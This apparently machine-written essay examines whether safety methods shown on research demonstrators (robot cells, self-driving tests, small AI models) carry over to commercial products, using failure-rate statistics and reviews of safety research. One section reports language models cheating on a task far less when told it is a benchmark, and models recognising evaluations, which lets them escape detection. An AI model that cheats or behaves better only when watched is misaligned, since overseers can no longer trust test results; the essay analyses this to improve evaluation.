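# Do safety methods proven on research demonstrators hold up in commercial products?

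## Demonstrators, assurance and what counts as success in deployment

A demonstrator is a system that researchers build or borrow to show that a method works under realistic but limited conditions, before any commercial use. In safety research, the method is a way of preventing harm, and the system may be a trial robot, a prototype medical device, a test vehicle or a small AI model. Published work on such methods often ends with a successful demonstration, which doesn't establish whether companies will adopt the method, whether it will still work in their products, or whether they will keep it running. Safety methods that work inside products attract little attention, so the common suspicion that most methods fail at one of these stages needs checking.

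In an invented example, a robot arm in a factory cell hands parts to a worker, with no fence between them. A simple protection is a light curtain, a row of beams that cuts the motor whenever somebody breaks one. This is safe, but it halts production every time the worker leans in. A research group has written a new controller that reads a distance sensor, slows the arm as the worker approaches and stops it only at close range. No factory owner wants to try this first on a live line, so the group builds a copy of the cell, called a demonstrator. The group then pushes a dummy towards the arm a few thousand times, smears dust on the sensor, pulls out a cable, and counts the runs in which the arm stopped too late. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, list a real project on such robots among the 22 demonstrators they reviewed.

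The University of York, in its *AAIP press release* (2018), offered up to £500,000 for each demonstrator project in robotics and autonomous systems. Applicants had to start from existing work, turn it into something usable in trials, involve regulators, and produce results relevant to other fields and technologies. The last condition is demanding, but it matters because researchers build a laboratory mock-up mainly to learn about systems they have not tested, rather than to show that the mock-up itself is safe.

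### Assurance, hazards and safety cases

The runs with the dummy are part of assurance, the work of producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe. A system can be safe without assurance. The new controller might never hurt anyone, but a factory owner with no evidence of that would still be right to refuse it.

Assurance starts from hazards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as "any event or activity that has the potential to cause harm". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. In the factory cell, an arm that moves while a hand is within reach is a hazard. The risk depends on how likely the arm is to hit the hand and how hard it would hit.

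A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for what the British Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* calls "a given application in a given operating environment". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to industrial disasters, notably the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

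A small calculation shows why that limit matters. Suppose the controller needs half a second to detect a person and stop the arm, and people walk at 1.6 metres per second. A person covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the controller must react when the person is at least 0.8 metres from the arm's reach. The safety case for the mock-up might rest on this figure and on thousands of runs without incident. In a warehouse where people run for the loading bay at 3 metres per second, a person covers 1.5 metres in the same half second, and the controller reacts too late. The software is the same and the evidence from the mock-up is still sound, but the safety case no longer supports the conclusion that the arm will stop in time.

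### The readiness scale

Many engineers use technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9, to describe how mature a technology is. The table paraphrases the version in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* and adds what each level could mean for the invented controller.

| Level | What the technology has reached | The controller in the factory cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles, observed and reported | Measurements of how people approach machines |
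| 2 | An idea for an application | A proposal to slow the arm by distance |
| 3 | Proof of concept by analysis and experiment | A simulation of arm and worker |
| 4 | Components that work in a laboratory | Sensor and controller stop a motor on a bench |
| 5 | Components that work in a relevant environment | They stop a real arm in a rough mock-up |
| 6 | A prototype system that works in a relevant environment | A full copy of the cell, with dust and a moving dummy |
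| 7 | A prototype that works in the operational environment | One line in a working factory |
| 8 | The final system, complete and qualified by tests | The finished product, ready for sale |
| 9 | The final system, successful in real operation | Customers run it on their own lines |

A "relevant" environment reproduces the conditions that matter most, while an "operational" one is the real place of use. NASA's page is inconsistent at level 6, where the heading uses "operational" and the hardware description uses "relevant". The table follows the hardware description.

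Research projects usually stop around the middle of the technology readiness scale. *Appendix VIII*, from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, puts laboratory demonstrations at about level 4. Innovate UK's *CAM Pathfinder*, a grant competition for self-driving transport, requires projects to reach level 5 or 6 by the time they finish, after 9 to 18 months and with up to £2 million of public money. Products begin higher up. ATI's *Technology Readiness Levels* defines an aerospace technology at level 7 as fit to enter the design of a particular aircraft, at level 8 as having passed its tests against all customer requirements, and at level 9 as flying in an aircraft on the market. So a project can do everything its funder asked and still leave three or four levels of work, and there may be no one else to do it.

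The scale also ends at the first successful operation, so a controller that one customer ran for a month and one that a thousand customers have run for ten years are both at level 9.

### Adoption, generalisation and retention

"Does it hold up in commercial products?" therefore contains three questions.

Adoption means a company uses the method in a product or in its development process. Generalisation means the method still works under conditions other than those of the original test. Retention means the method stays in use and switched on after it is introduced.

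A method can pass two of the tests and fail the third. Suppose a maker of packaging machines buys the new controller and ships it in every machine, so the method passes on adoption. An insurer compares thirty factories before and after, and finds that injuries have fallen by as much as expected from the mock-up, so the method has also generalised. But the arm slows whenever somebody walks past, and the night shift misses its targets. Within a year, supervisors in most of the factories have found the maintenance setting that turns the controller off, and have left it off. An evaluation in month three would have rated the method a success, while one in month fifteen would have found that it still works when switched on but protects almost nobody because it is usually off.

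A method can also generalise well and find no buyer, perhaps because of its price or timing. The worst outcome may be a method that does not work outside the laboratory but that companies adopt and keep, because everyone then relies on it. Preston and colleagues cite a 2019 study of software that classifies skin lesions. The software beat clinicians on images similar to those it had learned from, but its accuracy dropped significantly on images from elsewhere. A hospital that bought it because of the first result would have had no warning of this drop. Specialists use the term distribution shift for such a difference between the cases used to develop a method and the cases it is later used on.

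A method must be adopted before it can be retained, but researchers can measure generalisation before any sale if they have access to the product or to realistic cases. A missing result on generalisation often means only that nobody had this access.

### Small AI models as demonstrators

AI researchers face the same questions about their own methods, including probes for language models. A language model learns from large amounts of text to perform tasks such as writing, translating and summarising. Like most current AI models, it is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts these strengths, called weights. When the model processes an input, its units produce numbers called activations, which change with every word while the weights stay the same. Because the activations depend on the input, a small classifier called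 a probe can check them for signs of, for example, harmful intent in a request.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model learns patterns from a very large body of data. Post-training shapes how it behaves, for instance by training it further on good examples or by rewarding desirable answers. An alignment technique is a method for making an AI model behave as its developers and users intend, or for detecting when it does not, so a probe can count as one. Many alignment techniques are part of post-training. A production model has gone through a company's full training process and is available to customers. Bengio and colleagues point out that the product customers use also includes filters, a chat interface and other software, which the company combines with the model.

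Most researchers outside the large companies cannot examine the inside of a production model, and few could afford to train one. They use a small model with public weights because it is cheap, they can see inside it, and they can break it on purpose. The robotics group built a copy of the cell for much the same reasons. A "model organism" is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to show a fault, such as a hidden bias or a bad habit that appears only on a secret cue. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) traces the idea of a controlled stand-in to biology. Because the researchers planted the fault, they know the right answer and can score any method for finding it. Such a test is at roughly level 4 on the readiness scale, perhaps level 5 when it uses realistic requests.

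A research demonstrator has to resemble the model it stands in for, and sometimes it does not. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 published model organisms, all small models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The training that installed the rule had also damaged the models in other ways. They kept about 86% of the original's score for ordinary conversation, but only 47% on a measure of how closely their written reasoning resembled the original's. When Wang and colleagues installed the same rules with a gentler training method, much of the damage disappeared. They also tested nine tools for uncovering the rule. One of them, which translates activations into words, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. A poor result on the damaged models would have reflected the damage more than the tool's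 quality. Crude training can also make a tool look better than it is, by leaving traces in the activations that make a fault unrealistically easy to find.

Better construction can repair that weakness. Two others come from the production models themselves.

A company that sells a robot arm may leave the design alone for years, but AI companies retrain or replace their models every few months, so a result can go out of date within months. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a test of two versions of an Anthropic model on a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The older version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it, while Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the line was added. Four days earlier, peralice had written that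 current models lacked this sensitivity. The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it tentative, but it is a clear case of a finding about one version failing to carry over to the next.

The other weakness is that a language model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, whereas the dummy's approach in the same experiment looks the same to a robot arm whether or not the arm is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers scored highest in its family. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model so often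 remarked that it was being tested.

It is unsettled how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Figures from Anthropic suggest a larger effect. In its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judging model linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company published next to nothing on whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for test awareness. Developers can at least compare how often a model mentions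 being tested during safety tests and during ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison, but notes that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

AI researchers can test whether a technique carries over to a commercial product more easily than the robotics group can. A company can try a promising technique from a small model on its production model without building a factory, and can repeat the trial on the next version. When nobody knows whether an alignment technique generalises, it is usually because researchers lack access to a production model or companies are unwilling to run the test.

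### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish what follows from a successful test, and under which assumptions, before a product is sold. Reviews and surveys show how researchers usually evaluate their methods and what reasons practitioners give for not using them. A case report proves that an outcome is possible and often explains how it happened, but it can't show how likely the outcome is. Field studies and trials, which measure a method's effect among ordinary users in ordinary workplaces, give the best evidence on whether results generalise. Crash investigations reconstruct how protection failed on one occasion, while fleet data give the rate of failure over millions of miles. Experiments on production models directly test whether an alignment result from a small model can be reproduced in one that customers use. Records of the safety measures in commercial models show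 which measures companies adopted and how long they kept them, as far as the companies disclose this. When the reasons for a commercial decision are public, they can explain why a firm rejected or dropped a method that worked.

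## Theory: what a successful demonstration can and cannot prove

Suppose the robotics group pushes its dummy at the arm 3,000 times, and the arm stops in time on every run. This is evidence that late stops are rare, because the group would probably have seen one if they were common. It doesn't prove the arm will always stop in time, but a short calculation shows how rare late stops must be.

### From clean trials to a failure rate

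Let p be the probability that the arm stops too late on any one run. If the runs are independent and p never changes, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The values that survive satisfy

(1 − p)^n ≥ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≥ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

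p ≤ 3/n

With 3,000 clean runs, the group can rule out failure rates above 1 in 1,000. The same bound applies to hours of operation, so after 10,000 clean hours the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 per hour. If customers then run the product for a million hours in total, that rate would produce about 300 failures. The true number might be zero, but the test can't show which. A single failure during the test would raise the upper bound to about 4.7 in 10,000 per hour.

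*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. To calculate that probability, somebody has to state how likely the various failure rates were before the test began.

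The derivation also requires independent trials that resemble real use. If the group pushes the dummy along the same line at the same speed 3,000 times, the result is closer to one trial than to 3,000.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

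That is the easiest case because it assumes no failures. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed when some failures occur.

| What the driving must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The failure rate to within 20%, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
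| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Using the 2013 rate makes little difference. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the American rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At a rate of 1.4, the required distance falls to about 214 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before they release a car. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. This doesn't mean that Waymo has almost passed the test for deaths, because the test requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers puts deaths and serious injuries in a single category. But the distance is far greater than the table's requirements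 for injuries and crashes, so driving after release can settle the question for common harms if the public is willing to share the road while the miles accumulate.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that road test results support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) adds that every software update, perhaps weekly, and every change in the surroundings could invalidate the earlier experience. He also notes that the human baseline varies a great deal and that companies have an incentive to cherry-pick.

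### One failure in a billion hours

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that Kalra and Paddock mention neither of two aerospace papers that had made the same argument more than twenty years earlier. The aerospace version is more extreme. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that they began their paper because some safety-critical systems had to fail less than once in a billion hours. This requirement is less absurd than it sounds, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure across 1,000 aircraft with a working life of 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

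In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to confirm a very low failure probability by testing. A flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours, so a tester with one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the average wait would still be 114 years.

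Engineers also fix each fault as it appears, so the program improves, and perhaps they can extrapolate that improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six successive versions. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these figures and extended it to the required level. On that projection, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program. Frequent faults appear early, so most of those that remain are rare. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

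Littlewood and Strigini also give a simple rule. An observer who starts with no knowledge of a system, and has seen it run for t hours without failure, should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. Ten thousand hours without failure would justify even odds of ten thousand more, but the same odds for a billion hours would require observing a billion hours without failure.

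Littlewood and Strigini applied similar reasoning to the record of a development method, and the result is directly relevant to demonstrators. Suppose a safety method has succeeded in all of n independent projects, and nobody had any idea beforehand how likely it was to succeed. The expected probability of success in the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For ten successes out of ten, that is 11/12, or about 92%. This is high but far from certain, and it assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones. For software, they knew of no convincing way to measure that resemblance.

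Industrial standards do not solve this problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while another part states that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

Testing is still practical when the target is modest. A claim of at most one failure in 1,000 trials needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, which the robotics group could finish in a few weeks. The arguments from aerospace apply to failures that are too rare and too serious to wait for.

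### Can earlier evidence shorten the test?

Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer seems a poor model for judging a road test. Before a company sends a car onto public roads, its engineers have run simulations, inspected the design and tested the brakes. An assessment of the car's safety should take that evidence into account.

Bayesian inference is the standard way to weigh the evidence from a demonstration. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. But nobody has a complete prior, so the assessor has to invent most of it. When the test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the invented part.

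Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior from the assessor. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the assessor needs only to be 90% confident that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers. Infinitely many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test. If the test has no failures, this prior puts 90% probability on a failure rate of exactly one hundredth of the human rate. It puts the other 10% on a rate just above the human rate, which is too high to be acceptable but low enough to be hard to detect.

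Raising confidence from 90% to 95% means raising the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, so the driving only has to multiply them by 19/9, or about 2.1. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds by about e^((h − g)n), where h is the human death rate per mile and g is one hundredth of h. This factor reaches 2.1 at 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure.

An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. One who starts with even odds needs about 273 million, practically the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure. The whole reduction in mileage therefore comes from the prior, which somebody has to justify.

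Zhao and colleagues suggest that the justification could come from a simple backup system that contains no machine learning and brings a car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional means and look up how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to have faults. This seems reasonable for a car with such a backup, but it is much harder to see what could serve as the backup for a language model, which has no comparably simple component that could stop every harmful answer.

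The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor its surroundings change. Zhao and colleagues examined what happens when they do. If the first version has completed its 69 million clean miles and the assessor is 99% sure that a new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the new version needs 170 million, which is more than the first version needed. This is because the assessor had strong direct reasons to trust the first version, but has only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse. The same figures apply when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city.

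A death during the test also raises the mileage needed. After one death, the assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles to claim a rate of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, over three times as many as an assessor who began with a flat prior. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim of a lower death rate than the one in the prior.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that coarse operational data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. They consider a monitor that decides whether to let a car proceed or to intervene. A coarse log might record four failures in 50,000 decisions without recording which were missed dangers and which were false alarms. Even with a better log, if the monitor brakes and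 no crash follows, engineers still have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually by simulation.

Researchers have proposed many other ways to shorten road tests. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) assessed them against ISO 21448, a standard for driver assistance and automated driving. All had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace field testing. A more modest proposal, which Salako and Muhammad attribute to Bishop and colleagues, is to release cars in stages and let each stage of safe operation justify the next. This limits the damage if the early confidence was misplaced, but the product is in use before the demonstration is complete.

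### Rare harms and false alarms

A detector can generalise perfectly, with exactly the same error rates in a product as on a test set, and still be far less useful in the product if what it is meant to detect is rare there.

Suppose a detector catches 99% of harmful requests to a language model (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Researchers often test such detectors on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, but in live use the share of requests that are harmful, called the base rate, may be tiny. The table uses an assumed base rate of one in 100,000.

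| | Balanced test set | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 20,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Harmful requests | 10,000 | 100 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 9,900 | 99 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 10 | about 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 99.9% | about 1% |

The last row is the detector's precision. It drops sharply because there are now 100,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, so even a very small error rate on the harmless ones produces far more false alarms than there are harmful requests. A probe on a commercial model such as Google's Gemini may well have to work under conditions like these. Another common score, the area under the ROC curve, doesn't reflect this drop because it measures how often a detector ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one, regardless of how many there are of each. Salako and Muhammad mention that it can mislead when one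 class is much rarer than the other.

Half of the detector's flags would be correct only if it flagged at most about one harmless request in 100,000. By the 3/n bound, demonstrating this takes 300,000 harmless requests without a false alarm. A test of 1,000 harmless requests with no false alarms is still compatible with as many as 30,000 false alarms in ten million.

Whether 1% precision is a failure depends on what happens after a flag. If the company blocks the user, it blocks about 100 innocent people for every guilty one and will probably switch the detector off. If a flag only triggers a slower and more careful check, 10,000 extra checks in ten million requests may be a small burden. If the second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the detector's, it would flag 98 harmful requests and only 10 harmless ones, raising precision to about 91%. But that independence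 is doubtful. Littlewood and Strigini discuss experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs tended to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are harder than others. Similarly, a harmless question about poisons is likely to confuse both the detector and the second check.

Car engineers face this problem too, because an automatic emergency brake spends nearly all its time in traffic with no emergency. In an example from ISO 21448 that Betschinske and colleagues work through, the brake must not cause unintended braking more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. This requirement limits false alarms per mile, so it already accounts for how rarely the brake is needed.

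### Equal on the test, different in use

The calculations so far assume that the trials resemble real use. When they don't, the 3/n bound can be far too low. Suppose 10,000 trials without a failure limit the failure rate to 0.03%, but 1% of the cases in real use are of a kind that never came up in the trials. The trials give no information about those cases, so the system could fail on all of them. The limit on the overall failure rate is then about 1.03%, or 34 times higher, and more trials of the same kind could lower it only to about 1%.

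This is distribution shift in its simplest form. Machine learning adds a further difficulty. Suppose the robotics group replaces its distance sensor with a camera and a neural network, and everyone in the training pictures wears an orange safety vest. The network might learn to slow the arm for people, or for anything orange. Both rules fit the training pictures equally well and score perfectly on test pictures from the same factory, but only the first would slow the arm for a visitor in a grey coat.

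D'Amour and colleagues made this problem widely known in 2020 as underspecification, meaning that the training data and the usual test do not determine which of several rules the network will learn. They trained the same kinds of model several times, changing only details such as the random numbers that set the starting weights. The copies scored almost equally on the usual test, but their scores differed on stress tests. One example was a model that looks for eye disease in photographs, which they tested on a type of camera absent from its training.

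McCoy and colleagues found a more extreme case in language at about the same time. They trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs that swapped the subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", scores ranged from 0% to 66%. A team that trained one copy and published its standard test score would not have known how well that copy handled the swapped pairs.

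Later work is more encouraging. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues compared many models, mostly for images, on familiar and on shifted data. Accuracy fell on the shifted data, but the better models usually stayed better, and on many of the datasets a model's accuracy on familiar data predicted its accuracy on shifted data very well. This suggests that an improvement on the standard test will often carry over, at least on average, although Teney and colleagues (2022) found real datasets on which higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on shifted data. For safety, the average is frequently the wrong measure, because a method can keep most of its accuracy and still fail on exactly the cases it was meant to handle.

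Underspecification is also one reason a result may not hold after retraining. Each training run may produce a different rule, even if the company follows the same recipe.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design or program meets a written specification. It seems to avoid these problems because it covers every case the specification allows, including those no tester would think of. For the original controller, the group might prove that the arm always stops before it touches anyone if people approach at no more than 1.6 metres per second, the arm stops within half a second, and the sensor reports the true distance.

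The proof is still correct, but it does not apply to the warehouse where people run, because one of its assumptions is false there. The safe-distance formula for self-driving cars also depends on assumptions, such as how hard other cars can brake.

Littlewood and Strigini saw two weaknesses in proofs. The first is that people and proof-checking programs make mistakes, though the two researchers expected better techniques to greatly reduce these. The second, more fundamental weakness is that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, not to the product itself in the world. Bridge builders have the same problem and deal with it by making the bridge stronger than the calculation requires. Software has no obvious equivalent, because it often has no quantity like load against which to leave a margin.

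In 1993, some researchers thought that proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but could not yet do so for any. That judgement is now out of date, because researchers have since verified entire compilers and operating-system kernels. But these proofs also depend on assumptions, for example about the hardware, which the researchers list.

A proof therefore shifts the uncertainty to its assumptions. If the proof is sound, the arm can hit someone only when an assumption fails, so the probability of a collision is at most the probability that somebody runs, the sensor misreads or the arm stops late. The group must estimate those probabilities by observation, so the 3/n bound applies again. This is still a gain, because measuring how fast people walk in a warehouse is far easier than waiting for collisions. The controller can check some assumptions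 while it runs, and stop the arm if anyone moves too fast. A sound proof about a simple backup system is also the sort of evidence that could justify the strong prior in the calculation by Zhao and colleagues.

### Systems that react to being tested

Distribution shift is usually an accident, in which the trials differ from real use because nobody thought to test a case like the grey coat. The problem is worse if the system behaves differently when it is in a trial.

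In the best-known case, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen in 2015 of fitting diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test. The cars met the limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. No number of additional laboratory tests would have revealed this. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, whereas a language model can become sensitive to tests during training without anyone intending it.

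A rough calculation shows the effect on the bound. Suppose a model recognises a fraction r of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, while in the rest it behaves as it does in real use, where it fails at rate p. The tester then sees failures at the rate (1 − r)p, so n clean tests show only that

p ≤ 3/(n(1 − r))

With 10,000 clean tests and r at 90%, the limit on the failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. As r approaches 100%, the tests stop giving any limit. Real models don't fit this calculation exactly, and current ones vary in how often they recognise a test. But peralice's test of Fable 5.2 shows that the effect can be large. Testing that model only with the line about the benchmark would have underestimated its rate of cheating without the line by a factor of about five.

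Making tests look more like ordinary use helps only while the system can't tell the difference, and the tester may not know when it can. A company can also compare the system's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in a sample drawn from ordinary use, which represents that use because of how it was collected. This requires records detailed enough to recognise a failure, and failures that are frequent enough to appear in the sample and mild enough that the company can tolerate a few while it counts them.

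## Reviews and surveys: how safety methods are evaluated and why practitioners pass them over

The bounds on failure rates from testing theory are useful only if someone has run a test. Researchers in system safety, the branch of engineering that deals with hazards in whole systems such as aircraft and railways, often publish methods without testing them.

### Methods that nobody has tested

Rae, Nicholson and Alexander (2010), in *The state of practice in system safety research evaluation*, classified two years of papers from the System Safety conference of the IET, a British engineering institution, by the kind of knowledge each paper contributed and how that knowledge was evaluated. A small group reported observations and evaluated them well. A much larger group gave advice on how engineers should work, with no evaluation. Most of these advice papers also left out details that other researchers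 would need to evaluate the advice later.

For the robot arm, a paper of this kind might set out ten steps for finding the hazards in a factory cell and then apply them to a made-up cell. This shows that an engineer can follow the steps, but not whether the steps turn up more hazards than an experienced engineer would find unaided. To test that, researchers would need at least two groups of engineers working on the same cell, one with the steps and one without.

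Two years of one conference, some sixteen years ago, is a narrow base for judging a whole field, but Rae came to much the same view a decade later. Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) write in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* that systematic reviews keep finding many publications on each safety theory but very few evaluations, mostly poor ones. The manifesto is partly personal opinion, as they acknowledge, but its history of the safety case is hard to dismiss. When the journal *Safety Science* first mentioned safety cases in 1996, industry was already using them widely. Researchers then spent twenty years on notations and rules for writing them. In 2016 a review across industries, by some of the same researchers, still listed the effectiveness of safety cases as needing research.

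Standards have a similar weakness. In *Understanding safety engineering practice*, Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) point out that the techniques in IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related electronics, are based on committee members' experience rather than measurements. They also criticize researchers who evaluate a new method only by showing how it could have prevented a famous accident. This test is easy to pass because the analyst already knows what went wrong.

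The manifesto suggests that thin evidence is not why companies ignore safety research. Industry quickly took up safety cases, questionnaires on "safety climate" (roughly, how seriously workers think their employer takes safety) and STAMP, a model that explains accidents by uncontrolled interactions within a system, all before anyone had properly tested them. Wide adoption is therefore poor evidence that a method works. For example, hardly anyone has checked whether safety cases prevent accidents, though they may well do so.

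### The York demonstrators

The offer of up to £500,000 per demonstrator came from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a £12 million programme at the University of York that ran from 2018 to 2023. According to *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review*, an announcement by Lloyd's Register Foundation, the charity that funded the programme, it produced 26 demonstrators worth over £5.5 million in total. That is an average of a little over £200,000 each, enough to pay a few researchers for a year or two and buy some equipment.

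Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 of the projects. Seven were in health and social care, four in road vehicles and three in shipping, and the other eight ranged from aviation to quarrying. One team flew drones through a working mine, another studied fire detection on board small satellites, and a third worked on robots that share a factory cell with people.

The reviewers found only one project, ASSIST, that had applied a method for understanding the wider work system, which includes the people and organisations around the machine. ASSIST adapted an AI platform for emergency calls, already piloted in Copenhagen, for the Welsh Ambulance Service. Its researchers observed and interviewed staff, and grouped their findings under people, tasks, tools, organisation, physical surroundings and external environment. They also mapped everyone the software would affect.

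Three other teams used STPA, a hazard analysis based on STAMP that looks for unsafe interactions between the parts of a system, including its human operators. A team working on fruit-picking robots instead listed hazards and scored their severity, but the reviewers could not tell whether it had considered the full system. A test with one robot and one dummy can show that the robot stops safely in front of a picker, but not that the stopped robot could still cause an accident if other pickers start to walk around it into the path of a tractor.

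The count of one in 22 needs some care, because the reviewers work at York, which ran the programme, and were looking for an approach they favour. They also judged the projects afterwards, from what each had published. Some projects, such as a legal study of liability for ships steered from shore, could hardly have used this approach. But even if half the projects were excused for that reason, one in eleven would still be low for a programme about safety in real settings. The one exception began with an existing product and a particular ambulance service, which may have given its team much more reason to study a real workplace.

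Preston and colleagues did find that many teams had consulted stakeholders, one of the most common human-centred practices in the projects. One team surveyed medical staff, carers and potential users about a robot for assisted living. Consultation can reveal what people want from a machine, but they may not foresee how it will change their work. The reviewers give the example of an automated system in intensive care that draws nurses away from the bedside.

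None of this shows whether companies adopted the methods. Lloyd's Register Foundation credits the demonstrators with influencing safety thinking around the world and helping organisations make evidence-based decisions. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy, the programme's successor at York, has a page on the programme's impact, *Assuring autonomy for the benefit of all*, which mentions relationships with the NHS, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the Alan Turing Institute and the German research organisation Fraunhofer. These partners are useful, especially for changing regulation, but none is a manufacturer. Neither source names a company that put a demonstrated method into a product.

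No independent study seems to have followed the 26 projects into industry. The clearest sign of reuse is that at least two of the health projects used AMLAS, the programme's guide to building a safety case for a machine-learning component, but both projects belonged to the programme. It would not be hard to contact all 26 teams and their partners, ask which methods are still in use and where, and check the answers with the companies. Until someone does, the programme's rate of adoption is unknown, and it would be wrong to assume that it is zero or to accept the funder's account without checking it.

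### Asking the people who could use the methods

Companies rarely publish their reasons for passing over a safety method, so researchers survey practitioners. Several of these surveys cover formal methods, which use mathematical models and rigorous reasoning to establish a system's critical properties. Formal verification is the best-known example.

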